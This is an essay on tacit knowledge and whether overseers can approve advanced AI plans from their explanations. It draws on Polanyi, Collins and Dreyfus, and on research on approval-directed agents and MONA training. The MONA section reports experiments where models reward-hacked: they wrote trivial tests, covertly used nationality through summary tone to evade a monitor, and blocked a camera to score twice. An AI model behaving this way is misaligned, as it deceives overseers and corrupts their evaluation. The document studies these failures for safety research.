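# Tacit knowledge and the limits of explaining AI plans

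## Approving a plan on the strength of its explanation

Approval by explanation is a way of controlling advanced AI systems in which a system may carry out a plan only after an overseer has received and checked the reasons for it. The overseer is a person or group, possibly helped by AI tools. But human experts such as doctors, chess players and engineers often judge well without being able to say how. Philosophers call what they draw on tacit knowledge, which shows in what someone does but which they cannot fully put into words. If AI systems that outperform every human expert also rely on tacit knowledge, the reasons the overseer needs may not be available. Philosophy, psychology, AI research and the theory of computation all bear on whether that would make approval by explanation impossible in principle or only difficult in practice.

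Suppose an AI system has drawn up a hospital's staff rotas for some years, with good results, and now proposes a plan for the whole of next year. The plan closes one surgical ward in March, moves most hip and knee operations to the autumn, and hires nurses now for a unit that is half empty. The system forecasts shorter waiting lists and no extra deaths. The director asks why the ward should close in March. The system's explanation is that similar arrangements turned out well in the records it learned from. When she presses for more, she gets either a restatement of the forecast or a table of several thousand small correlations that she cannot assess. She can approve the plan anyway, or refuse it and perhaps lose a year of better care.

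Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the same choice in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

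Approving the plan and seeing what happens suits the hospital badly, though people judge much expert work this way. A year-long plan can cause harm before the results are in, and the director would learn of the results partly through records that the system helps to keep. People do sometimes approve a large undertaking on reasons alone, and the director would like to be able to do the same. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers and astronomers expected to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its parts were well-understood modules.

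### Approval-directed agents and MONA

Christiano proposed approval-directed AI in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes it using a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess program plays moves that Hugh thinks are good, whereas a goal-directed one plays moves that win. Christiano concludes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able.

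He also suggests ways to raise that limit. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so the imagined Hugh can have powerful computers, many assistants and far more time than a real decision would allow. Hugh can also rate smaller choices. In chess, he might rate the program's choices about which lines to explore rather than the final move, and a very large number of sensible small choices could add up to much stronger play than his own. Christiano accepts that a system built this way may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and counts that as an advantage. So an overseer could approve every part of a decision and still not understand the whole. Christiano was cautiously optimistic, but one of his three main worries was whether approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer.

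Under this definition, Hugh could rate on a hunch. But in the interview, Christiano wants people to reward a proposed decision because they understand why it is good, not because it had good consequences that they can't explain. Others call this idea process-based supervision. Holden Karnofsky used that name and gave Christiano most of the credit for the idea, according to *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*.

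*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method targets reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it. It is aimed especially at reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and neither looks wrong alone.

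Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. In the ordinary version, training favours the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later ones, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Because of the later terms, a system can learn to do something now that pays off twenty steps on. That includes strategies no human would have thought of, and it also includes tricks no human would notice. MONA drops those terms and puts one in their place:

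r₀ + A

A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She can take her time, commission research, or ask the agent for its reasons, but she must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The trained system can still plan for the distant future, but training rewards it for doing so only in ways that looked good to her. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that such an agent gains nothing by influencing later states or rewards. It still gains by influencing A, for instance by persuading the overseer that a useless action is valuable, and they note that letting the agent explain itself first can make this problem worse.

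The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model read a programming problem, wrote its own test cases, and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that did little more than pass them, so its measured score was high but its score on held-back tests was poor. Under MONA, its measured score was lower and its score on the held-back tests was higher.

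The second environment is closer to the hospital director's position because the decision is based on written reasons. The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. A second model monitored the summaries and penalised any hint of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow gave the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality gave it every time. Ordinary training produced near-perfect decisions and almost no penalties. The model had learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the tone then determined the decision. To the monitor, these summaries looked like sober financial assessments. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's results got much worse. The model trained with MONA stayed at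 about the 70 per cent possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect it.

In the third, a toy grid world, an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it registers the block, so an agent that first parks a block in front of the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that the final rate of reward hacking was 91.5 per cent under ordinary training and zero under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath then replaced the exact approval signal with one that a model had learned from examples. The hacking did not return, but the best of these agents showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained them for about 1,500 steps, against roughly a million in the original, so the low figure may be weak evidence about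 learned approval itself.

These small-scale results support the claim about incentives fairly well. They don't test the harder half of the proposal, because in all three environments the approval came from a formula or another model, and no agent had to persuade an overseer by explaining a plan she would not have thought of.

### The price, and the reply

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that developers who use the method give up agents whose plans are incomprehensible but happen to be really good. The paper's example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder but that later proved brilliant. Training with MONA would have been unlikely to find it. The three researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose capacity for harm they considered limited, but they think the tradeoff is probably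 worth making for strongly superhuman systems.

An overseer might hope to recover some of the lost plans by giving outcomes a little weight. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task. They let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used its result as the approval, and the hidden use of nationality returned. They describe a range of ways to construct approval, with safety falling roughly as approval depends more on outcomes. Under the strictest, the overseer credits an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. They expect that a slightly looser rule, under which she predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, will be right in many cases. This requires less of her, since evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one.

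They also respond to the objection that this training gives up too much. They argue that the agent need not be limited to what a human would do. It can work at a speed and scale that open up new strategies, and it could devise a novel strategy and explain to people why it would work. Once the overseer has followed the explanation, the plan is no longer incomprehensible and she can approve it.

That reply matters a great deal. If an agent can nearly always explain its best ideas, the method has little downside beyond the time spent explaining. But if its best ideas come from the part of its competence that it cannot put into words, the director again has only her table of correlations to go on.

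### The argument in four premises

In the following argument for the pessimistic case, a checkable step is a claim small and clear enough for the overseer to judge correctly without trusting whoever made it.

1. Expert competence includes things that the expert cannot state.
2. What the expert cannot state, nobody can state in checkable steps.
3. Superhuman AI competence is of this kind.
4. An overseer may approve a plan only on reasons that she can check.

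An overseer must therefore either refuse a superhuman AI's best plans or approve them without understanding them, however hard anyone tries to explain them.

The first premise is about experts as they are, while the second makes a much larger claim about every possible explainer with any amount of time. A colleague, a scientist who studies the expert, or another AI might be able to state what the expert cannot. The third premise is appealing because much of AI systems' skill appears to consist of learned heuristics, which are reliable shortcuts acquired from many examples and not derived from stated principles. The hospital system's forecast would be an example. The fourth premise is a rule that people could choose to relax, and nobody could apply it to every small action anyway. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve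 each action in a long chain, and approval belongs at defined points that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. By that standard, closing a ward would surely require approval.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes most of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He holds that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain, and that no output humans can check would be powerful enough to save the world. He adds that words only trace our real thoughts. In his example, someone in the thirteenth century who is shown a correct design for an air conditioner would not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

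That is a good picture of the director's trouble, but the thirteenth-century reader's trouble has a cure. Someone could teach them how gases behave when they are compressed and allowed to expand, and then the same drawing would make sense. So the example supports the view that an explanation may have to be much longer than the plan it explains, and may have to begin a long way back. It gives no reason to think that there is no explanation. (Yudkowsky has a separate worry, that the AI may be trying to deceive its overseers, and a physics course would not help with that.)

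*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes the claim of principle more directly. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see an AI's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they have full access to the reasoning but its operations exceed what a human mind can follow. A diligent reader can follow even a judge's 200-page opinion, because judge and reader think in the same general way. Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case for a superintelligence, because if its advantage comes from operations that humans cannot perform, it would lose that advantage by reasoning only in human terms. This conclusion is hasty, because people can often confirm an answer they could never have found. For example, someone can verify a factorisation by multiplying two large primes, even if finding those primes by hand would have taken a lifetime. Rost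 allows that if the barrier turns out to be opacity, part of the problem becomes an engineering problem.

### Three limits

Yudkowsky's example and Rost's definition point to different obstacles, so it helps to distinguish three limits. The strong limit is the claim that no finite set of checkable steps could express the competence. The length limit is the claim that such steps exist but are too many to realistically produce or check. The practical limit is the claim that a manageable explanation exists but nobody has found it yet.

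Any of these limits could be the one stopping the hospital director. Perhaps the March closure works because one group of patients goes home late every spring for lack of home care, and a good analyst would find this out in a month. Then she faces only the practical limit and should hire the analyst. Or the forecast may rest on forty thousand small regularities, none of which matters much alone. If she could check each in an hour, the job would take her about twenty years of full-time work, and the plan is for next year. This is the length limit, which effort can at least partly overcome. She could divide the work among many people or AI systems, check a sample, or have two AIs debate the plan and judge only the point on which they disagree. None of this would help under the strong limit, because there would be no list of steps to divide or sample.

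Only the strong limit justifies the words "whatever effort" in the conclusion of the four-premise argument. Under the length limit, the director may still have to refuse the same plan on the same day, but because of how much effort checking takes this year, which can change.

### Explanation, justification, check and understanding

When the director asks "why March?", she could be asking for several things. A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the decision, rather than giving a plausible story made up afterwards. A justification is an argument that the decision is right, whether or not the system reached it that way. A check is something she does to establish that a claim is true, such as counting the beds herself. Understanding means grasping why the plan works, so that she can say how it would do in other circumstances, for instance if influenza arrived late and filled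 the wards in March.

Any of these can occur without the others. The loan summaries from the ordinary training run justified the decisions by income and expenses, but they were not faithful, because the decisions depended on nationality. A clerk can check every sum in the hospital's budget without knowing why the plan should succeed. The table of correlations might be a faithful, if limited, explanation and still not give the director a justification she can use.

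In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes text that has the form of an explanation but is used to win approval. He calls this epistemic-form language doing cybernetic work, where "cybernetic" means that the words aim to bring about an action. In his example, a coding agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. This could be a true account or a gloss to head off questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, a reviewer can check that claim. Lumbroso grades reasons as legible if a third party can read them, contestable if they come with what would overturn them, and verifiable if they can be tested against what the agent does. Stopping at legible reasons is dangerous because people may accept a bad plan on the strength of its explanation. In an experiment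 he cites by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The four-premise argument looks weaker once these terms are separated. The first premise, that experts cannot report how they reached a judgement, concerns faithful explanation, while the fourth requires a justification that the overseer can check. A mathematician may not know where a conjecture came from and still prove it, and nobody rejects the proof for that reason. Similarly, the hospital system might be unable to report why it settled on March and yet produce an argument for March, based on staffing figures and admission records, that the director can check line by line.

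How much that helps her depends on what the argument covers. A sound argument that waiting lists will fall doesn't address infections on the wards that take the extra patients, and a system with something to hide could leave those out. A mathematical proof settles the only question anyone asked about the theorem, but a hospital plan has side effects, and the director needs reasons about those too, including some she would not think to ask for. A faithful explanation would help her there because it would show what the system was actually aiming at.

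## Polanyi on knowing more than one can tell

The first premise, that experts know things they cannot state, comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. He set out the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote the line people now quote, "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi's standard example is recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend from a crowd of thousands, but they can't say how, and any description they give would fit millions of strangers. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, describes how the British police tried to help witnesses with a file of 550 slides of different eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness picked the closest match for each feature, and the police combined the choices into a portrait, which was still only one clue among others. Even a photograph is sometimes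 not enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice called Gold, and recognised him only from a film of him walking.

Polanyi's other favourite example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist may have no idea how she stays upright, or the wrong idea, and still ride well. He concludes that she knows how to make the small movements that keep her balanced, since she makes them, but cannot say what they are.

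Polanyi explains both cases by how attention works. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail but relies on the feeling of the handle in the palm. Polanyi calls the awareness of the nail focal and the awareness of the handle subsidiary, and he describes knowing as attending from the handle to the nail. In the same way, people attend from the features to the face, and from hundreds of muscular movements to the ride. If they focus on the particulars instead, they tend to lose their grasp of the whole. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to keep playing, and the word "table" stops meaning anything to someone who repeats it twenty times while listening to its sound.

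This is a good reason to expect that experts can't report their grounds while they are working, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody can, since someone else can film the pianist's fingers. Polanyi agrees that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill and may help in training. He allows that people might find out how cyclists balance, and insists only that they can ride without knowing this. But he adds that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment must still discover the knack of combining them.

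The experiments Polanyi cites fit this reading. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) describes work by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock at the right syllables, but could not identify those syllables when questioned. In another experiment, by Hefferline and colleagues, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. Both groups of subjects had knowledge they could not tell, but Lazarus and McCleary had the list of shock syllables, and Hefferline's team recorded the twitches by amplifying their electrical signal a million times. These results support the first premise and, if anything, count against the second, that nobody can state what the expert cannot.

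Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, argue that some tacit knowledge is harder to get at than this. They describe a computer memory that stores linked records and has two settings. In one, it repairs every clash between stored addresses. An auditor can then retrace any path through the records exactly, but no path ranks above another. In the other, it leaves the clashes in place, and they produce a confidence score that is higher for direct paths than for roundabout ones. Repairing the clashes removes the score, much as watching his fingers stops the pianist from playing. They conclude that people can state this sort of knowledge only under conditions in which it no longer exists. But they say people can state the general law behind the score. An auditor could therefore learn how the ranking works, though not by retracing it step by step as it happens.

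### A rule does not apply itself

Polanyi also argues more generally that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, and that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Suppose someone who has never seen a car learns the driving manual by heart. He must still work out which objects the manual refers to and what counts as doing what it says. If a second manual explains how to use the first, he has to understand that one too. However many manuals he has, at some point he must understand one without further instructions.

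The physician Stephen Henry, writing in the journal of the Polanyi Society, notes that a decision chart for diagnosing rashes is useful only to a doctor who can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn, since otherwise she would pick up the wrong chart. A page on telling them apart might mention colour and texture, but she would still have to recognise those on the patient. Pointing leaves the same difficulty, because a child who sees someone point at a brown dog and say "dog" has to work out that the word doesn't mean "brown". Polanyi thinks that a learner who works out what the teacher means has discovered something the teacher could not tell her.

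The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had used a similar regress argument in a 1945 lecture and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the view that acting skilfully means first considering propositions about how to act and then following them. Ryle pointed out that people can consider propositions well or badly. For example, a chess player may know every maxim but think of the wrong one. If considering propositions well always required first considering others, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing that certain things are true.

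Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that the regress needs two assumptions. The first is that whenever people do something, they use knowledge of how to do it. The second is that whenever people use knowledge that something is true, they first consider the proposition. The first assumption is plausible only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how. But people constantly use what they know without intentionally considering it, as when someone opens a door by turning the handle while thinking about lunch. If considering a proposition need not be intentional, the first assumption doesn't cover it, and the regress stops. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride, and knows this in a practical manner connected with being able to do it.

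In *Second natures*, a chapter of their book *Tacit Knowledge*, Gascoigne and Thornton (2013) agree with Stanley and Williamson that practical knowledge has content, but defend Ryle's argument that it comes before knowledge of facts.

It matters little to premise 2 whether Ryle or Stanley and Williamson are right, because deciding whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge doesn't settle whether it can be put into checkable steps. If Ryle is right, the cyclist doesn't ride by consulting propositions, but a physicist may still be able to write down true ones about why the cyclist stays up. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the cyclist does know a fact, namely that *this* is a way to ride, where "this" refers to something she does. Someone who reads that sentence in a report will learn nothing about balance.

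### Three reasons for not telling

The sociologist Harry Collins draws a more useful distinction. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates three reasons why knowledge may go untold, which he summarises in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to the book's reviewers. Relational tacit knowledge is untold for no deep reason. People may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that anyone needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is untold because of how human bodies and brains work. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals pick it up by living in it, as they do when they learn what counts as rude. The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to someone who lacks the knowledge. Collins thinks that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee".

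Collins's best-known case is the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"), which uses carbon dioxide gas. In the 1970s, after laboratories in the United States had built working ones, he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to do the same. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) quotes his finding that no scientist succeeded using only published or other written sources, and that everyone who succeeded had got something crucial from personal contact. Even a scientist who had already built one working laser had unexpected trouble building a second.

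This case supports premise 2 less strongly than it first seems to. The builders were competent physicists, and their written instructions weren't enough, but one of the things missing from the instructions was the length of a wire. The lead at the top of the apparatus had to be short, because its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) affected whether the laser worked. Early builders who copied an existing design got a short lead without knowing that it mattered. Once someone noticed, it could be explained in a sentence. Collins now classes a lot of what the laser builders knew as relational, so the British groups mostly faced only the practical limit.

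Thornton objects that the wire was not a case of tacit knowledge, because nobody knew anything about it. The leads were short because people copied them, not because anyone was sensitive to their length. That seems right, and it makes the laser a better model for the hospital system than it is under Collins's description. Training can preserve a pattern that works even if no person or part of the system has a reason for it. The explanation of why it works may still be short, and an investigator may find it.

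An explanation can be useless for doing something but good enough for checking a claim about it. In the laser case, a physicist who could not have built the laser could still measure the inductance of the lead. Most of Polanyi's examples are about doing things rather than checking claims about them.

### The bicycle as a worked example

Polanyi gives a rule for staying upright. A cyclist who starts to tip over must steer into a curve on that side, and the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of her speed divided by the angle of lean. The rule follows from elementary mechanics. If the bicycle leans at an angle a, gravity tends to tip it further, in proportion to g tan a, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Riding round a curve of radius r at speed v tends to tip it back, in proportion to v²/r. The two cancel when

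r = v² / (g tan a)

and for small angles tan a is close to a itself, which gives Polanyi's version. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius comes to about 29 metres. If the lean doubles, the cyclist needs a curve about half as wide. If instead her speed halves, she needs a radius of only about 7 metres.

No beginner ever learned to ride from this formula, and Polanyi calls such knowledge ineffectual until the rider has absorbed it into the skill. But an engineer who has never sat on a bicycle could take a rider's speed and lean from a video and use the formula to check whether she was turning sharply enough. According to Thornton, Collins replied to Polanyi that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by the formula. Collins adds that a bicycle would fall over more slowly on the Moon, which would give a rider more time to think. He concludes that the obstacle is human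 reaction time, not the nature of the task.

The formula describes a steady curve. It doesn't describe how the cyclist gets into one or how her nerves and muscles control the handlebars. So it can justify a given turn by showing that it will keep the bicycle up, but it can't faithfully explain how this rider produced the turn. The justification is enough for an engineer checking the turn. People also dispute whether discrete rules can ever capture continuous movement exactly, but the engineer needs only a good approximation.

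Thornton finds it odd to say, as Collins does, that the robot makes bicycle riding less tacit, because the human rider knows no more than she did before someone built it. He suspects that Collins has shifted from what people know to the tasks they perform. This is a fair point about the word "knowledge", but an overseer is interested in the task. Premise 1 is about what the rider can say, while premise 2 is about what anyone can say about riding. Collins's robot is evidence about premise 2, and Thornton's objection does not challenge that evidence.

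### How far Collins's "explicit" helps an overseer

Relational and somatic knowledge may still pose a problem. According to Charles Lowney's review in the Polanyi Society's journal, Collins recognises four ways of making knowledge explicit: saying more, translating from one code into another, building a machine that does the job, and giving a scientific explanation. The hospital director can use a fuller account, a translation or a scientific explanation, but a machine that does the job may be no use to her because she already has one.

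Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial face recognition system that can identify up to 30 people at once through a webcam. It turns each face into a list of numbers, which nobody can interpret individually, and compares the list with stored ones. By Collins's standard, a machine like this goes some way to making face recognition, Polanyi's favourite example, explicit. It works by a finite series of calculations, and a patient clerk could check every one of them. But she would learn only that the machine had calculated correctly, not why those calculations pick out the right person.

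Somatic knowledge therefore gives some support to premise 2, but not to its strong reading. Lowney notes that, for Collins, the instructions for reproducing in another medium what a human body does might be far too long to be practical, and that Collins treats this as a matter of logistics. Logistics may be all that matters to someone who has to decide before March, but the obstacle is still the length limit rather than the strong limit.

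Collective knowledge seems to give the pessimist a stronger case. In Collins's example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on what people in the baker's society expect of bread. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins locates such knowledge in society itself, with individual brains connected somewhat as neurons are within one brain. Henry takes Collins to have shown that not even supercomputers or armies of researchers could make this knowledge wholly explicit. Collins is more careful, saying that he is making no prophecy and that a scientific explanation of social life might turn up tomorrow.

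Part of Collins's case rested on what machines could not do. As Lowney describes it, Collins would credit a machine with tacit knowledge once it responded fluently to language with the right language. Present-day language models do this in writing, having learned largely from text. So it seems a machine can absorb a good deal of a community's unwritten knowledge without anyone setting it out as rules. This counts against the idea that only human members of a society can have such knowledge, but it doesn't help the overseer much, because nobody has put the knowledge into words.

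Still, she may be able to check a particular case without a general rule. In a study Henry describes, a patient said she was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than the previous one. Nobody has a formula for kindness in doctors, but a director who shares the patient's culture can watch a recording of the appointment and usually judge correctly whether the doctor was kind. If a plan depends on a claim like that, the claim can be a checkable step for her, though not for a stranger to that culture. Collective knowledge gives premise 2 real support only when the competence depends on a way of judging that the overseer doesn't share and can't readily learn.

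### Showing as well as saying

Gascoigne and Thornton hold that tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that a skilled person can articulate by showing it in a particular situation. This puts them between Polanyi and people who think a manual can capture everything. They deny both that all knowledge can be put into words that mean the same in every context and that some knowledge cannot be articulated at all. Meek (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge*, a review of their book, illustrates the view with the instruction to do this, here, now. Nobody can tell what "this" means without being there. Gascoigne and Thornton (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and language*, add that the pupil must be ready to see what the demonstration is about.

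Premise 2 sounds less convincing once one sees that a checkable step need not be a sentence in a report. A ward sister might take the director to six beds in March and say that these patients are well enough to leave but have nobody to look after them at home. The director can check this by asking the patients, even though the claim is about these particular people in this ward.

Polanyi says that medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in a chest X-ray. A radiologist can point out a shadow to a colleague in a second, but the director can't check that step herself. She might be able to check it if she trained, or if she hired a radiologist she had independent reason to trust. Demonstration also requires something the pupil can learn to perceive. If the system's forecast rests on forty thousand small regularities spread over years of records, there may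 be nothing on the ward to point at, and the director faces the length limit again.

Meek complains that Gascoigne and Thornton get Polanyi backwards by treating explicit knowledge as the ideal and trying to show that tacit knowledge measures up to it. On her reading, Polanyi thought that all knowing involves relying on some things in order to attend to others. She may well be right about Polanyi. But she agrees that people can often put into words at one moment what they rely on at another. She says she could drive someone to the airport while talking philosophy, and could also teach that person to drive. So she is closer to the book on the point that bears on premise 2 than her complaint suggests.

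### Whether the regress proves too much

That leaves Polanyi's general argument that no explanation is wholly explicit. If it is sound, it applies to every explanation people have accepted. A clerk who adds up the hospital's budget can't write down everything she relies on when she reads a 7 or carries a ten, and she would need more unstated knowledge to understand whatever she did write down. Yet she finds mistakes, and another clerk who checks the same figures finds the same ones. Relying on unstated knowledge therefore doesn't by itself make checking impossible.

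Polanyi did not draw that conclusion, and it doesn't follow. The regress shows that whoever reads an explanation must bring some skill that the explanation does not contain. Premise 2, however, is about the skill of the expert who produced the plan. A step is checkable if the overseer can judge it correctly, whether or not she can say how she does it. So even if the regress is sound, she could still be able to check many steps.

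A defender of premise 2 could narrow the argument so that it doesn't apply to the clerks. Perhaps explanations work between people because they have had similar training and go on in similar ways. Thornton discusses Collins's example of continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone writes 10, 12, 14, 16. But someone told to "add 2" might write 82, 822, 8222, and at a football match the right continuation might be "who do we appreciate?" Collins thinks that no rule could exclude every such misreading, and that a society's shared tacit knowledge has to fill the gap. Thornton, following Wittgenstein, replies that there is usually no gap to fill. People may be able to doubt what someone means in certain circumstances, but it doesn't follow that they always do, or should.

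With an AI system, the circumstances may well justify doubt. Suppose the case for closing the ward in March includes the claim that the other wards will be safely staffed. The director takes "safely" to mean that every night shift will have enough experienced nurses. The system learned the phrase from records in which it meant only that the wards met the legal minimum. She could check the claim, agree with it and be wrong about what she had agreed to. This worry is more serious than the one raised by the bicycle example, and it gets worse the less the overseer and the system have in common.

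But she can check for such misunderstandings. She can give the system last winter's rotas, ask which shifts were safely staffed, and compare its answers with her own. If they disagree about even one shift, she has found the problem and can ask the system to restate its claim in terms of experienced nurses per shift. No number of tests would prove that they will agree about every future rota, but she has no such proof about her deputy either.

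## Dreyfus on expertise without rules

Polanyi held that skilled people rely on things they can't state. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician there, went further. They thought experts can't state their rules because they no longer follow any. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report funded by the US Air Force, set out the idea. They later renamed the stages and brought the model to a wide readership in their book *Mind Over Machine* (1986).

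### Five stages of learning to drive

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) uses a learner driver as one of his examples. The novice gets rules that mention only things anyone could recognise without experience, such as "shift to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10". These rules work badly on the road, because the car stalls if she shifts too soon on a hill. The advanced beginner has learned to hear when the engine is racing or straining, and shifts by the sound. No description of those sounds can replace hearing a few examples.

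By the third stage, competence, the driver notices more than she can deal with, so she has to decide what matters. Coming off a motorway on a curved ramp, she considers her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, and concludes that she is going too fast. Then she works out whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. She chose the plan herself, so she feels responsible if the car skids. The proficient driver feels at once that she is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it. The expert lifts her foot off the accelerator and puts the right pressure on the brake without having to decide.

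Chess players progress in the same way. A novice adds up the values of the pieces, while a grandmaster sees the move. In one paper, the Dreyfus brothers estimate that a master can distinguish 50,000 types of position, and in another they put the figure at 100,000.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that the expert driver has stopped using the old rules, not that she runs through them too quickly to notice. She now responds to each situation as she has learned to respond to others like it. If a passenger asks why she braked, she can give a reason, but it will be the sort of reason a competent driver would have acted on. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, they write that the expert is "forced to remember rules he no longer uses".

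The Dreyfus brothers thought that demanding reasons could do harm. They describe a ballistics expert who has seen thousands of bullets and is certain that a particular bullet came from a particular gun. A court won't accept that, so he has to talk about individual marks and the principles connecting them, but he is no expert at explaining these. Lawyers then look for witnesses who are good at giving convincing reasons, and wise but honest ones go unheard. An overseer who approves plans based only on their explanations might make the same mistake. But the court has a point, because the witness's certainty is worth little until someone has tested him on bullets from known guns.

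Even if the brothers are right about the driver, her explanation may give the passenger all he needs. The driver says that the road was wet and the bend was sharp. This may not be a faithful explanation, since she braked before thinking of either, but the passenger can see the wet road and the bend, and together they justify braking. A lower-stage reason fails when it is too crude to support what the expert did. In chess, for example, novices learn to exchange pieces whenever they gain material by it, a rule that would make every sacrifice a mistake.

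### From "no rules in awareness" to "no rules at work"

A very old rival view holds that experts still follow rules but are no longer aware of them. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks a religious expert for the standard by which he recognises piety, and gets examples instead. As the Dreyfus brothers tell it, Plato's answer was that such experts once learned the principles and have forgotten them. Edward Feigenbaum, who built some of the first programs meant to reproduce expert judgement, gave a modern version, saying that practice "compiles" knowledge. People once had to think hard about tying their shoes, and now they do it without paying attention to the steps.

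The Dreyfus brothers observe that beginners are aware of following rules and experts are not, and they conclude that experts follow none. The argument holds only if people would notice any rules they were following, and often they don't. Most English speakers have never noticed that the *s* in "dogs" sounds like a *z* and the *s* in "cats" doesn't. Yet they make the same distinction with words they have just heard for the first time, and a linguist can state the pattern in one sentence.

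The brothers saw the gap, and in the 1980 report they concede that there is "no in-principle argument" against the idea that the brain stores what it learns from examples as abstract rules. But they thought this idea had no experimental evidence for it either and was the less plausible account. They also had a better argument than introspection. If experts used the rules they report, a computer with the same rules and far greater speed should match them, but in the brothers' day such programs kept falling short. This shows only that the *reported* rules are not enough. Other rules, which no expert had thought to mention, might still have let a program match the experts.

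One study in the 1980 report illustrates this, though the brothers use it for a different purpose. Konecni and Ebbesen studied judges setting bail and passing sentence. In the laboratory, the judges followed the published guidelines. In court, where the researchers watched unobtrusively, the same judges relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys and probation officers. The brothers conclude that experience had taught the judges to trust experts rather than apply rules. Yet "do what the probation officer recommends" is itself a very simple rule. The judges' behaviour in the laboratory was a poor guide to what they did at work, which supports premise 1, that experts can't state all they know. But an outsider could describe what they did in court in one sentence, which counts against premise 2, that nobody can put that knowledge into checkable steps.

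In *Expertise and Intuition*, the psychologists Gobet and Chassy explain in detail how a chess master could see a good move without consulting rules and without any mysterious grasp of the whole. They build on Herbert Simon's idea that experts recognise familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and associate them with moves. In their theory, when a chunk comes up often, it grows into a template, which has a fixed core and empty slots that the player can fill in about a quarter of a second. This lets her build a picture of the whole board so quickly that it seems to arrive all at once.

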